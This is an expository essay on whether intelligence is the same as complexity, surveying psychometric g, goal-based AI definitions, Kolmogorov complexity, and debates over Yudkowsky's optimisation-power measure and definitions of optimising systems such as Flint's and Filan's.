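# Whether intelligence and complexity are the same thing: intelligence as optimisation, organisation, compression and efficiency

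## The question and the ideas it needs

Intelligence is, roughly, whatever makes a system good at reaching varied goals in varied circumstances. Complexity is harder to define even roughly, but the word usually refers to having many parts, many kinds of part, or relations among the parts that take a long time to describe. Writers on minds and machines often connect the two. Some treat intelligence as a kind of complexity, others as the power to organise matter, the ability to compress information, or efficiency in the use of time, energy or data. Each proposal offers a stand-in for intelligence, a quantity that is supposedly the same thing or can at least replace it in measurement.

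The human brain makes the link between intelligence and complexity seem natural. It has tens of billions of neurons and far more connections between them. People often call it the most complex object they know of, and it is also the most intelligent. Both intelligence and complexity seem to decline together in a mouse, a fly, or a worm with a few hundred neurons.

That pattern has several possible explanations. Intelligence and complexity might be the same property under two names. Intelligence might need complexity, as a large library needs a large building. Or the two might only share a history, since all animal brains belong to one family tree and may have gained parts and abilities over the same period without either explaining the other. Comparing more animals does not easily settle the question, because the two properties have had little chance to evolve separately in animals. Complex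 things that are not alive, or capable things that are not complex, make better tests.

### Four claims about complexity and intelligence

"Intelligence is complexity" can mean at least four things. The identity claim is that they are the same property, so measuring one measures the other. The weaker sufficiency claim is that anything complex enough is intelligent. The necessity claim is that anything intelligent must be complex, although many complex things may not be intelligent. The correlation claim is only that the two tend to occur together in some population of systems.

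If intelligence and complexity are the same thing, complexity is both sufficient and necessary for intelligence. They are therefore different things if even one very complex thing has no intelligence, which would refute sufficiency, or if one intelligent thing is simple, which would refute necessity. The two could still be correlated if both counterexamples existed, but a correlation holds only for a particular population. A strong correlation among mammals, for example, implies nothing about weather systems or computer programs.

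The claim that complexity is necessary for intelligence also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a system needs some minimum of complexity to be intelligent at all, after which further complexity is optional. The stronger version is that every increase in intelligence requires an increase in complexity. The brain intuition suggests the stronger version, but a person could easily accept only the weaker one.

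### What psychologists mean by intelligence

Psychological research on intelligence grew out of a statistical observation. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how well schoolchildren could tell apart sounds, lights and weights with how intelligent other people judged them to be. His first series covered 24 children, three senses and three judges, which gave nine correlations (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation). All nine were positive; the smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38. After correcting for measurement error, age and musical practice, he estimated the true correlation at about 0.58. At a boys' school where he could use examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, the average correlation was 0.51 before correction and 0.69 after.

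Spearman took such correlations to indicate "something common" to the abilities, but left the question of what it was to a "later and very different task". He admitted that his evidence was rough. In one series, the raw correlation between sharpness of the senses and intelligence was −0.25, and it became +0.41 only when he allowed for the children's ages.

The pattern has held up much better than one would expect from those early numbers. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between different abilities at roughly 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying variables. The broadest of these is the general factor, g, which typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in scores on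 a battery of tests. It is an open question whether g corresponds to anything in the head. Some models leave it out and treat the correlations as the result of many narrow abilities that influence one another.

In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a well-known attempt to put into words what the tests measure, the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson (1994) described intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. The Wall Street Journal printed her statement in December 1994, during the controversy over the book *The Bell Curve*, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. Much of it concerns differences in IQ between groups, which have no bearing on whether intelligence is complexity. People often cite the statement as a consensus. Gottfredson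 invited 131 researchers to sign it, of whom 100 replied in time and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, eleven did not know whether it did, and thirty had other reasons.

This literature links intelligence to the complexity of tasks, which does not show that the person or machine doing them is complex. According to the statement, a high IQ helps more as situations become more complex (novel, ambiguous, changing, unpredictable or many-sided). Gottfredson (1997), in *Why g Matters*, went further and argued, mainly from research on how employers select staff, that g essentially is the ability to deal with cognitive complexity. But a simple rule can be enough for a complex task. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall will find its way out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, however many turnings the maze has.

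Another school defines intelligence in terms of adaptation. Robert Sternberg, whose definition Gignac and Szodorai quote, describes it as the capacity to learn from experience and to adapt to one's surroundings, where different social and cultural settings may require different adaptations. Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad a criterion, since human skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make a similar point about survival: if success meant staying alive or leaving many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. These examples count against adaptation alone, but they are weaker against Sternberg's full definition, because skin does not learn from experience in any sense he would recognise.

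Gottfredson (1998), in *The General Intelligence Factor*, wrote that most experts used g as their working definition of intelligence, but psychologists had never given the word a single meaning. Jensen (1987) distinguished people who used "intelligence" for the sum of a person's mental abilities, people who used it for g, and "contextualists", who recognised a wide variety of abilities and skills. He thought it pointless to argue over definitions, but wanted each concept to have its own word.

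### Why g cannot settle the question

As a way to relate intelligence to complexity in general, g is seriously limited because it describes differences between members of a group. For this reason, Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, held that it is a mistake to think of g as a psychological process at all. Gignac and Szodorai explain the point with Hermann Ebbinghaus, who discovered basic facts about memory by experimenting on himself alone. Nobody could discover g that way, because a single person tested with no one to compare has memory and reasoning but no observable g.

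The calculation of g also leaves out anything that all people have to the same degree, however much their thinking depends on it. If everyone were equally good at recognising objects, that ability would contribute nothing to g, but a machine without it would still be helpless. So g can be used to rank people and predict how they will do at school or at work, but an engineer or a biologist studying an octopus can't use it to work out what a mind has to contain.

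The same limitation is more obvious in IQ scores. Test makers set the average at 100 and space out the other scores according to how people are distributed around it, so a score is always a position within some group. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because relative scores would work badly for machines. One machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the machines being compared keep changing.

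Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, which shows that positive correlations between abilities are not unique to people. These factors don't put a dog and a person on the same scale, because each one comes from differences within a single species.

### Intelligence as the reaching of goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence, by contrast, have mostly defined intelligence by what a system achieves. The best-known definition of this kind, by Legg and Hutter, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they express as a formula that adds up the agent's performance over environments. The definition doesn't refer to a brain, body or species. It also doesn't specify how complex the agent is internally, so it is useful as an independent standard for judging claims that complexity and intelligence coincide.

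The two traditions therefore use the same words for different things. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a pattern of shared variation among individuals, while computer scientists usually use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean either a machine at the human level or one that can handle many tasks without much help. Gignac and Szodorai want the two fields to share definitions. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system working through computational algorithms. They define AGI as whatever AI systems' scores on many different tasks have in common. By that definition, a population of weak programs could display AGI if the programs that did better at one task also tended to do better at the others. Gignac and Szodorai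 accept this, and expect AGI to appear across more or less the whole range of AI performance.

Their insistence on novelty is the more useful part for comparing systems. They cite two students who practised repeating lists of digits for about 250 hours and raised their limits to 68 and 82, when a typical adult manages about seven. In their terms, such practice produces expertise but does not raise intelligence. Later research by others found that training people on digits did not even improve their memory for letters. They judged the AI systems of early 2024 in the same way as the students, because the training data often contained the content of the tests. They also fault Legg and Hutter for not requiring that goals be novel, although a sufficiently wide range of environments will contain novel goals for almost any system. The reference to "computational algorithms" seems less useful. They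 define an algorithm as any set of rules or procedures that a computer uses to solve a problem, which excludes hardly anything a computer might do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the opposite approach and apply a psychological theory of human abilities to machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The theory they use, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, arranges human abilities in a hierarchy based on a century of factor analysis. From it they draw ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These totals don't show how much scores vary between areas. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term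 memory storage.

The method still takes its content from human tests. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it is an open question whether items adapted from those tests measure the same property in a machine, and validating the tests on people cannot answer it. The equal weights are also a choice. A more basic difficulty in relating complexity to intelligence is that most of the interesting cases, such as natural selection, cannot take the test.

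### Criteria for a good definition

With so many definitions on offer, it would help to have some way of choosing between them other than taste. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a preprint from January 2026, takes four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had faced a similar tangle over the word "probability". Carnap held that when people replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, it makes little sense to ask whether the replacement is true. The question is whether it is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals. He asked for:

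- Similarity to the everyday concept. The new definition should fit most cases where people already use the word. Defining intelligence as the time needed to run 100 metres fails here, however exact it is.
- Exactness. The wording should be free of ambiguity and should connect with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. The concept should help in stating general laws. Chen checks this by asking whether researchers can test for it, and whether the results carry over to the world outside the test.
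- Simplicity, which matters least and decides only between definitions that do about equally well on the rest.

Chen applies them to six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to the environment, learning efficiency, and prediction. Prediction does best, but it doesn't distinguish a person who foresees rain and takes an umbrella from one who foresees rain and leaves it at home. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

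Chen's verdicts are open to dispute. For instance, Chen treats learning efficiency as if it assumed unlimited data and computing power. But the best-known version, by the AI researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system acquires skills relative to its experience and built-in knowledge, which is nearly the opposite assumption. The criteria are still worth keeping, and one of Chen's applications bears directly on complexity. People who define intelligence as solving complex problems need the word "complex", because mice and even slime moulds can solve simple mazes. But what is complex for one solver may be trivial for another, and there is no agreed standard for measuring complexity. Chen considers this the definition's most significant flaw. Any explanation of intelligence in terms of complexity, whether of the problem or of the solver, must first define complexity.

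Carnap concluded that people had been using the word "probability" for two separate concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also name two concepts, one used for ranking people and the other the capacity to reach goals. Only the second applies to things as different as a program and an evolving population, so it is the one to compare with complexity, order and the other substitutes for intelligence.

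### Bits, entropy, preferences and shortest programs

Several of the proposed definitions rely on a small stock of mathematical ideas.

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Settling a choice among eight takes three bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough. More generally, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely outcomes carry more bits. Any particular run of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million and carries twenty bits.

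Entropy, in information theory, is the average number of bits per outcome, or how uncertain one is on average before looking. If the outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. Physicists use the word for a related quantity, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see. If twenty coins lie on a table and the observer knows only how many show heads, then "twenty heads" fits one arrangement, while "ten heads" fits 184,756 and so has much higher entropy. Order here means low entropy, whether or not the ordered thing is useful.

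A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from worse to better for a given system. It ranks any two outcomes as equal or one above the other, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a preference ordering in the thin sense that 20 ranks above 18 and 18 above 15. The thermostat doesn't need feelings for this, since it can be enough that the ordering explains what it does. Success can't be defined without some ordering. The same final position on a chessboard is a success for a player who wants to win and a failure for a parent who is trying to lose to a child. Given an ordering and a probability for each outcome, one can also measure in bits how unlikely it was to get a result at least as good as the actual one. This is the idea behind optimisation power.

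Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, usually a string of symbols. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of "01" repeated five hundred times is a thousand digits long, but a program can print it with one short instruction, roughly "print 01 five hundred times", so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with its length. When a thousand digits come from coin tosses, almost certainly no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

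Nearly all strings are patternless, because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. No program can calculate it for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string in fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

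Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are easy to confuse, since coin tosses score high on both. Entropy is a property of the source, here the coin and its probabilities, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the particular string that came out. If a fair coin happens to land heads a thousand times in a row, its entropy is still 1 bit per toss, but the string has almost no Kolmogorov complexity.

If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the claim that complexity is sufficient for intelligence is hard to defend, because a sequence of coin flips has more of it than almost any text or machine description of the same length. People who link complexity to intelligence usually mean a different measure, one that is low for both pure randomness and pure repetition.

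### Six test cases

Each of the following separates properties that brains combine.

- A random string, such as a thousand recorded coin tosses, has nearly the greatest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length and pursues nothing.
- A crystal has a vast number of atoms in a repeating pattern, and so a great deal of order that serves no end.
- A hurricane keeps up a large and intricate structure for days by drawing heat from warm sea water, with no evident goal.
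- A lookup table pairs every possible input with a ready-made answer, so it could in principle behave exactly like an expert while doing nothing except finding the right row.
- A chess program beats the best human players and can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter remark that brute-force search can largely take the place of thought in chess, and according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the game lost much of its standing as a proxy for thinking once IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997.
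- Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains through inherited variation and unequal reproduction, without foresight and without anything that resembles a brain of its own.

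## Intelligence as optimisation power

Solving a problem means picking one answer out of many possible ones. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) treated this picking as the whole of intelligence, at least for practical purposes. Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He wanted answers to problems, so he asked where to find them rather than what intelligence "really" was.

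Ashby thought new ideas could be found almost anywhere. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could have been any of 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify the equation. The molecules in a cubic centimetre of air keep colliding and turning left or right, and an observer could read those turns as binary digits. Ashby calculated that their turns produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and each false variation just as often. A child who doodles the equation along with false versions does no better than the air until he stops producing the false ones. Ashby concluded that people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, since new ideas are easy to generate and the skill lies in rejecting most of them.

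Intelligence tests fit this description. In one, a child sees a toy car, a dog and a shoe, and must then name the one the tester has covered. When the dog is covered, the child succeeds by selecting "dog" from all the words he might have said. *Intelligence*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's online dictionary of cybernetics, gives Ashby's phrase "appropriate selection" as its first definition.

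The amount of selection someone does depends on how many options they choose from, as well as on which one they choose. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green was a selection of one bit. His secretary then had to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which was a selection of 15.6 bits, even though both of them selected Green.

A designer can use the same method to build a machine that selects more than he does. Ashby's machine, the Homeostat, had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, and four needles. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, another part of the machine changed the settings in the boxes, drawing from about 300,000 random combinations until the needles settled. Ashby chose the test for success but did not foresee which combinations would pass. The method needs only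 a source of variety and something that rejects failures, so a fairly crude machine can carry it out.

### Optimisation power in bits

Counting the options works when exactly one answer is right. Most real choices have better and worse answers, and a measure of selection has to give credit for a good one that isn't the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed such a measure in two essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without any optimisation. The optimisation power behind an outcome *x* is then

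OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*),

where P is the probability under the baseline. If all outcomes are equally likely, P is simply the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals of this kind, gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best outcome out of eight. Two outcomes are at least that good, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst none, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. The score also depends on the baseline. If one of the two best outcomes would have occurred half the time anyway, reaching the second best scores only 1 bit.

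Bits from independent tasks add up. A system that hits a target covering 1/4 of the possible outcomes in one task (2 bits) and 1/8 in another (3 bits) has hit a joint target of 1/32, which is 5 bits. An outcome can reflect a lot of optimisation without being the best one available. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Faster and safer cars are possible, but only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would give a car at least as good.

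Yudkowsky described the score as the system's "negentropy", or negative entropy, relative to a preference ordering. In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, the entropy starts at 3 bits. Someone who then learns only that the outcome was at least second best has two possibilities left, or 1 bit of entropy. The optimisation power is the difference, 2 bits. The measure therefore depends on the system's preferences. If a switch decides whether the world survives and nobody knows its position, setting it correctly removes one bit of uncertainty about something that matters. The laws of physics require at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, for instance as waste heat, but nobody has preferences about that heat.

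### When it helps to assume a goal

The measure requires a preference ordering, and it is always possible to invent one after the fact that ranks the actual outcome highest. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion. After seeing the sequence, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that result and had 30 bits of optimisation power to get it.

Yudkowsky met this difficulty with a version of Occam's razor called minimum message length, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and the data. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes some bits, so the statement is worth including only if it shortens the description of events by more than that. Specifying the coin's supposed goal takes thirty bits and saves thirty bits, so nothing is gained. The chess computer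 Deep Blue passes the test easily, because an observer who assumes that it is trying to win can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves.

He added a second condition, that there is no better description that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, one could assume that it wants to, but "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as much. Whether something meets this condition depends on the observer. A mind that could calculate the activity of a whole human brain might not need the idea that people have goals.

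Yudkowsky also claimed that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of an optimiser. One reader objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about statistical significance. If any optimiser in the area is known to exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance gives a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimiser compared with without one, and the score in bits reflects only the probability without one.

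### Objections to the measure

Enlarging the set of possible outcomes can raise the score without making the task any harder. Suppose a program has to print a number, lower numbers are better, and it prints 0. If the printer can print ten digits, there are ten billion possible outputs and the score is about 33 bits. If it can print twenty digits, printing 0 scores about 66 bits. A more extreme task is to print ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two sequences qualify, so a one-line program that alternates 0 and 1 scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing a sequence of ten million digits that plays as a pleasant song is far harder but would score lower, because many more sequences qualify. If optimisation power were the same thing as intelligence, the one-line program would refute the claim that intelligence requires complexity.

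Yudkowsky accepted that the measure ignores difficulty. A reader had pointed out that finding the top of a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both tops are equally unlikely to be hit by chance. He replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. He thought that measuring how impressive a solution looks to people would require including a good deal about how people search. This is reasonable, but it means that scores on different problems are not comparable as measures of ability. A realistic baseline removes some of the inflation in scores. If the printer would have printed 0 when left alone, the program scores nothing in either case.

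The score also depends on a system's circumstances. A foolish king with an army and a treasury has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, because he can bring about things the peasant can't. A poor search program running on computers all over the internet may outscore a much better one on a single old machine. This dependence is a serious defect only if the score is meant to measure intelligence. People who worry about what a powerful AI might do to them need to know what it can bring about, whether through cleverness or through more hardware.

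The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), raised a different problem, that the measure accounts for how rare a good solution is but not for how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to hit than the human one but only slightly better, and nobody would have much reason to fear it. One reader answered that some problems leave little room for improvement, which is not the optimiser's fault. That is true, but the measure still cannot distinguish large gains from small ones.

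Information about how much better one outcome is than another matters most when outcomes are uncertain. In the example of eight equally likely outcomes, a system with an even chance of reaching the best (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as a system certain to reach the second best. If the best outcome is a cure for every disease and the other seven are small comforts, the gamble is far better, but if the second-best outcome is almost as good as the cure, the certain outcome is better. The ordering is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the ordering can choose correctly in both.

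Other ways to score a gamble are no better. One could copy the formula for entropy and add a bit for the uncertainty between the two results, but this gives the gamble 3 bits, the same score as getting the best outcome for certain. One could also treat every possible gamble as an outcome. But there are infinitely many gambles, and under a uniform distribution over them, getting the best outcome for certain has probability zero and therefore an infinite score.

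A simple average of bits of optimisation can even favour the worse option. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores about 0.58 bits, while one that gives an even chance of the best or the worst averages about 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher even though it is worth only 2 on average, compared with 3 for the guaranteed outcome.

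### The choice of baseline

All these scores depend on a baseline, and it isn't clear how to choose it. The baseline could be the outcome expected if the agent does nothing, the outcome expected if it takes some default action, or the state of things before it acted. These can differ a great deal.

Yudkowsky once described a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline for measuring the friend's optimisation power is a driver who turns at random. *Meaning and Agency* (December 2023) argues that this baseline is rather artificial. The passenger expects his friend to correct any random turns, so he doesn't believe they would leave him lost. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the driver is an agent while keeping the rest of his beliefs, which requires already knowing where the agent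 is. The essay concludes that the measure is more useful for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about measuring optimisation by how surprising the outcome is. Someone who writes an optimisation program and knows exactly where it will end up isn't surprised by the result, and it seems odd that the program should stop being an optimiser for that reason. One reader answered that the relevant surprise is how surprised one would be if one supposed that no optimiser was present, and this doesn't vanish when one learns that there is one. Another objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that a baseline reflecting this would have to include what makes tasks easy or hard, which was the thing to be measured. The same reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one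 that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are vastly different.

The objection about tacos seems hard to answer in general, but it has less force where the alternatives are well defined. In chess, for example, the baseline can be a random legal move, so a score in bits has a clear meaning. For a company or a government, the baseline is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the score is no more reliable than that guess.

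Finally, the economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the work of clever engineers. This explains some of what money does, but inherited land or an army can get results without anyone clever being involved. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits of optimisation power in an arbitrary domain.

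### Attempts to use utilities

The two 2023 papers try to fix the measure by using utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying all the utilities by ten, or adding a hundred to each, doesn't change what the agent prefers, so it shouldn't change a sound measure of optimisation either.

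*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first tries a direct adaptation of the original measure, which takes the share of baseline probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The new measure takes those outcomes' share of baseline expected utility, with utility measured from the worst outcome. The arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale then cancel out, but the score depends on which outcome is worst, even if that outcome can't happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, reaching the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 with a probability of zero raises the score to 1.58 bits.

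The problem, according to the paper, is that the score can be made arbitrarily low in this way. Under the paper's own formula, however, the score moves back to the one that Yudkowsky's measure gives. The adaptation also fails in the case that motivated it. The second best of three outcomes was supposed to earn more when it is nearly as good as the best, but it always earns zero because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

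The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) that optimising a system means making its state shorter to describe in some particular code. Efficient codes use short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four signals for "q". In a code designed for a world where houses are common and piles of lumber are rare, a building site with a finished house has a shorter description than one with a pile of lumber. Builders therefore shorten the site's description by building the house.

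Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a code of this kind. Each outcome's probability in the imagined world is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 1, 2 and 4, or probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The best code lengths are then about 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of the description. This expected length is the entropy of the real world plus a measure of how far the real world's probabilities are from those of the imagined one. An agent can therefore shorten the expected description by making the world more predictable or more like the imagined world.

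*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that these bits don't measure optimisation power. Doubling all the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but puts the best and worst outcomes 4 bits apart instead of 2. The bits are units of utility, so their size is arbitrary. Wentworth himself noted that every utility function has a family of matching codes. The equivalence may still be a useful way to think about goals, but we can't use it to compare two agents.

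*Optimisation Measures* then asks whether any measure could do what its predecessor wanted. It lists six formal conditions:

- Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- So does adding a constant to all of them.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
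- The score for a gamble is the weighted average of the scores for its possible results.

A seventh condition, which is informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

The main result is that a measure meets all six formal conditions only if it is expected utility, shifted so that the baseline scores zero, with some rule for fixing the unit. The averaging condition requires each outcome to have its own score. Because higher expected utility always means a higher score, these scores rank all gambles as the utilities do. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores are the utilities, apart from a change of zero and unit. The paper calls this an impossibility, which is slightly too strong, because a clever rule for the unit might still make the measure interesting. The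 paper presents the result as moderately strong evidence that the seven conditions are incompatible.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six conditions. It isn't continuous, because the score drops suddenly when an outcome just below the one reached improves to equal it. It also doesn't give zero when expected utility is unchanged, and it can favour the worse of two actions, as in the example of the sure thing and the gamble. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up only the averaging condition. On his proposal, the optimisation in an action is the smallest disturbance to the baseline probabilities that would have produced a result at least as good, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count.

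*Optimisation Measures* measures the disturbance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely at the baseline, raising the chance of the good one to 90% scores about 0.74 bits, raising it to 99% scores about 2.33 bits, and making it certain scores infinity. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for certainty, which seems more sensible.

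Using utilities to measure optimisation may be a mistake. Several readers thought that optimisation is only movement up an ordering of outcomes, and that utilities belong to the narrower idea of an agent, which needs them to choose between gambles. Natural selection optimises without comparing a 70% chance of one result with a 60% chance of another. Anyone who takes this view can keep the original measure and accept that it doesn't apply to gambles.

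### What counts as an optimiser

A number of bits doesn't determine which things are optimising. *The ground of optimization* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint, defines an optimising system by its behaviour over time. Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of starting arrangements, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way.

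One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, measures how wrong the guess is, adjusts it slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess with another positive number halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Builders working on a house are similar, because if someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

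Flint looks mainly at robustness, whereas Yudkowsky looks at the improbability of the result. Flint also doesn't require a system to be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A tree, for example, grows towards its full size and can recover even from being cut at the trunk, but it has no such division.

A ball in a bowl shows the difference between the two approaches. Suppose the bowl has 1,024 places of equal size where the ball could be. If the baseline treats them all as equally likely, a ball at the bottom has 10 bits of optimisation power. If the baseline includes gravity, the score is zero because the ball would have ended up there anyway. The rule about message length gives no reason to describe the ball as having a goal, because "balls roll downhill" already predicts everything it does. Flint does count the ball as an optimising system, though a weak one.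 Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom would make the system stronger, since the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. It would also make the system more fragile in another way, since changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable it or reverse its goal.

Many people will feel that this definition covers too much. *Defining optimization*, another attempt at a definition, calls such cases "boring" optimisation and says that people are mostly interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. A salt solution that forms the same kind of crystal however someone stirs it would probably also qualify.

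Definitions of optimisation may also be too broad and include things that merely make a difference. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argues against the idea that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap, but the cap is only a rigid object that someone designed for that purpose. Filan concedes that this example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since describing the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than describing it as having a goal. Flint's definition also excludes the cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

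Filan's other example is his liver. It is hard to describe, and his bank balance would be much lower without it because he would be dead, but it would be absurd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. Flint replies that a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, but that one can't in general ask which part does the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That seems right for a liver, but it is less helpful for a robot in a room, where it is obvious which part to switch off.

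A system can also be an optimiser without making a difference to the result. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan constructs such cases using a device from the philosophy of free will. A chess program might have an equally good program on standby, ready to take over if the first disappears. Removing the first program would not change the result, even though that program chooses all the moves.

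Examples like these led Filan to look for a definition based on internal workings, one that a person could check by reading a program without running it. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), quoted in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, define an optimiser in this way, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This excludes bottle caps, livers and balls. But requiring an explicit objective is demanding, and when Filan later looked back on his essay, he knew of no definition that met his original standard.

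### Natural selection as an optimiser

Natural selection is the hardest of these cases to classify, because it has produced better designs than any engineer but has no explicit objective. Yudkowsky counts it as an optimisation process. Shaking a box of atoms would almost never produce a rabbit, but selection produced rabbits over a few billion years by keeping the chance mutations that helped and discarding the others. This follows Ashby's scheme, with mutation as the source of variety and survival as the test.

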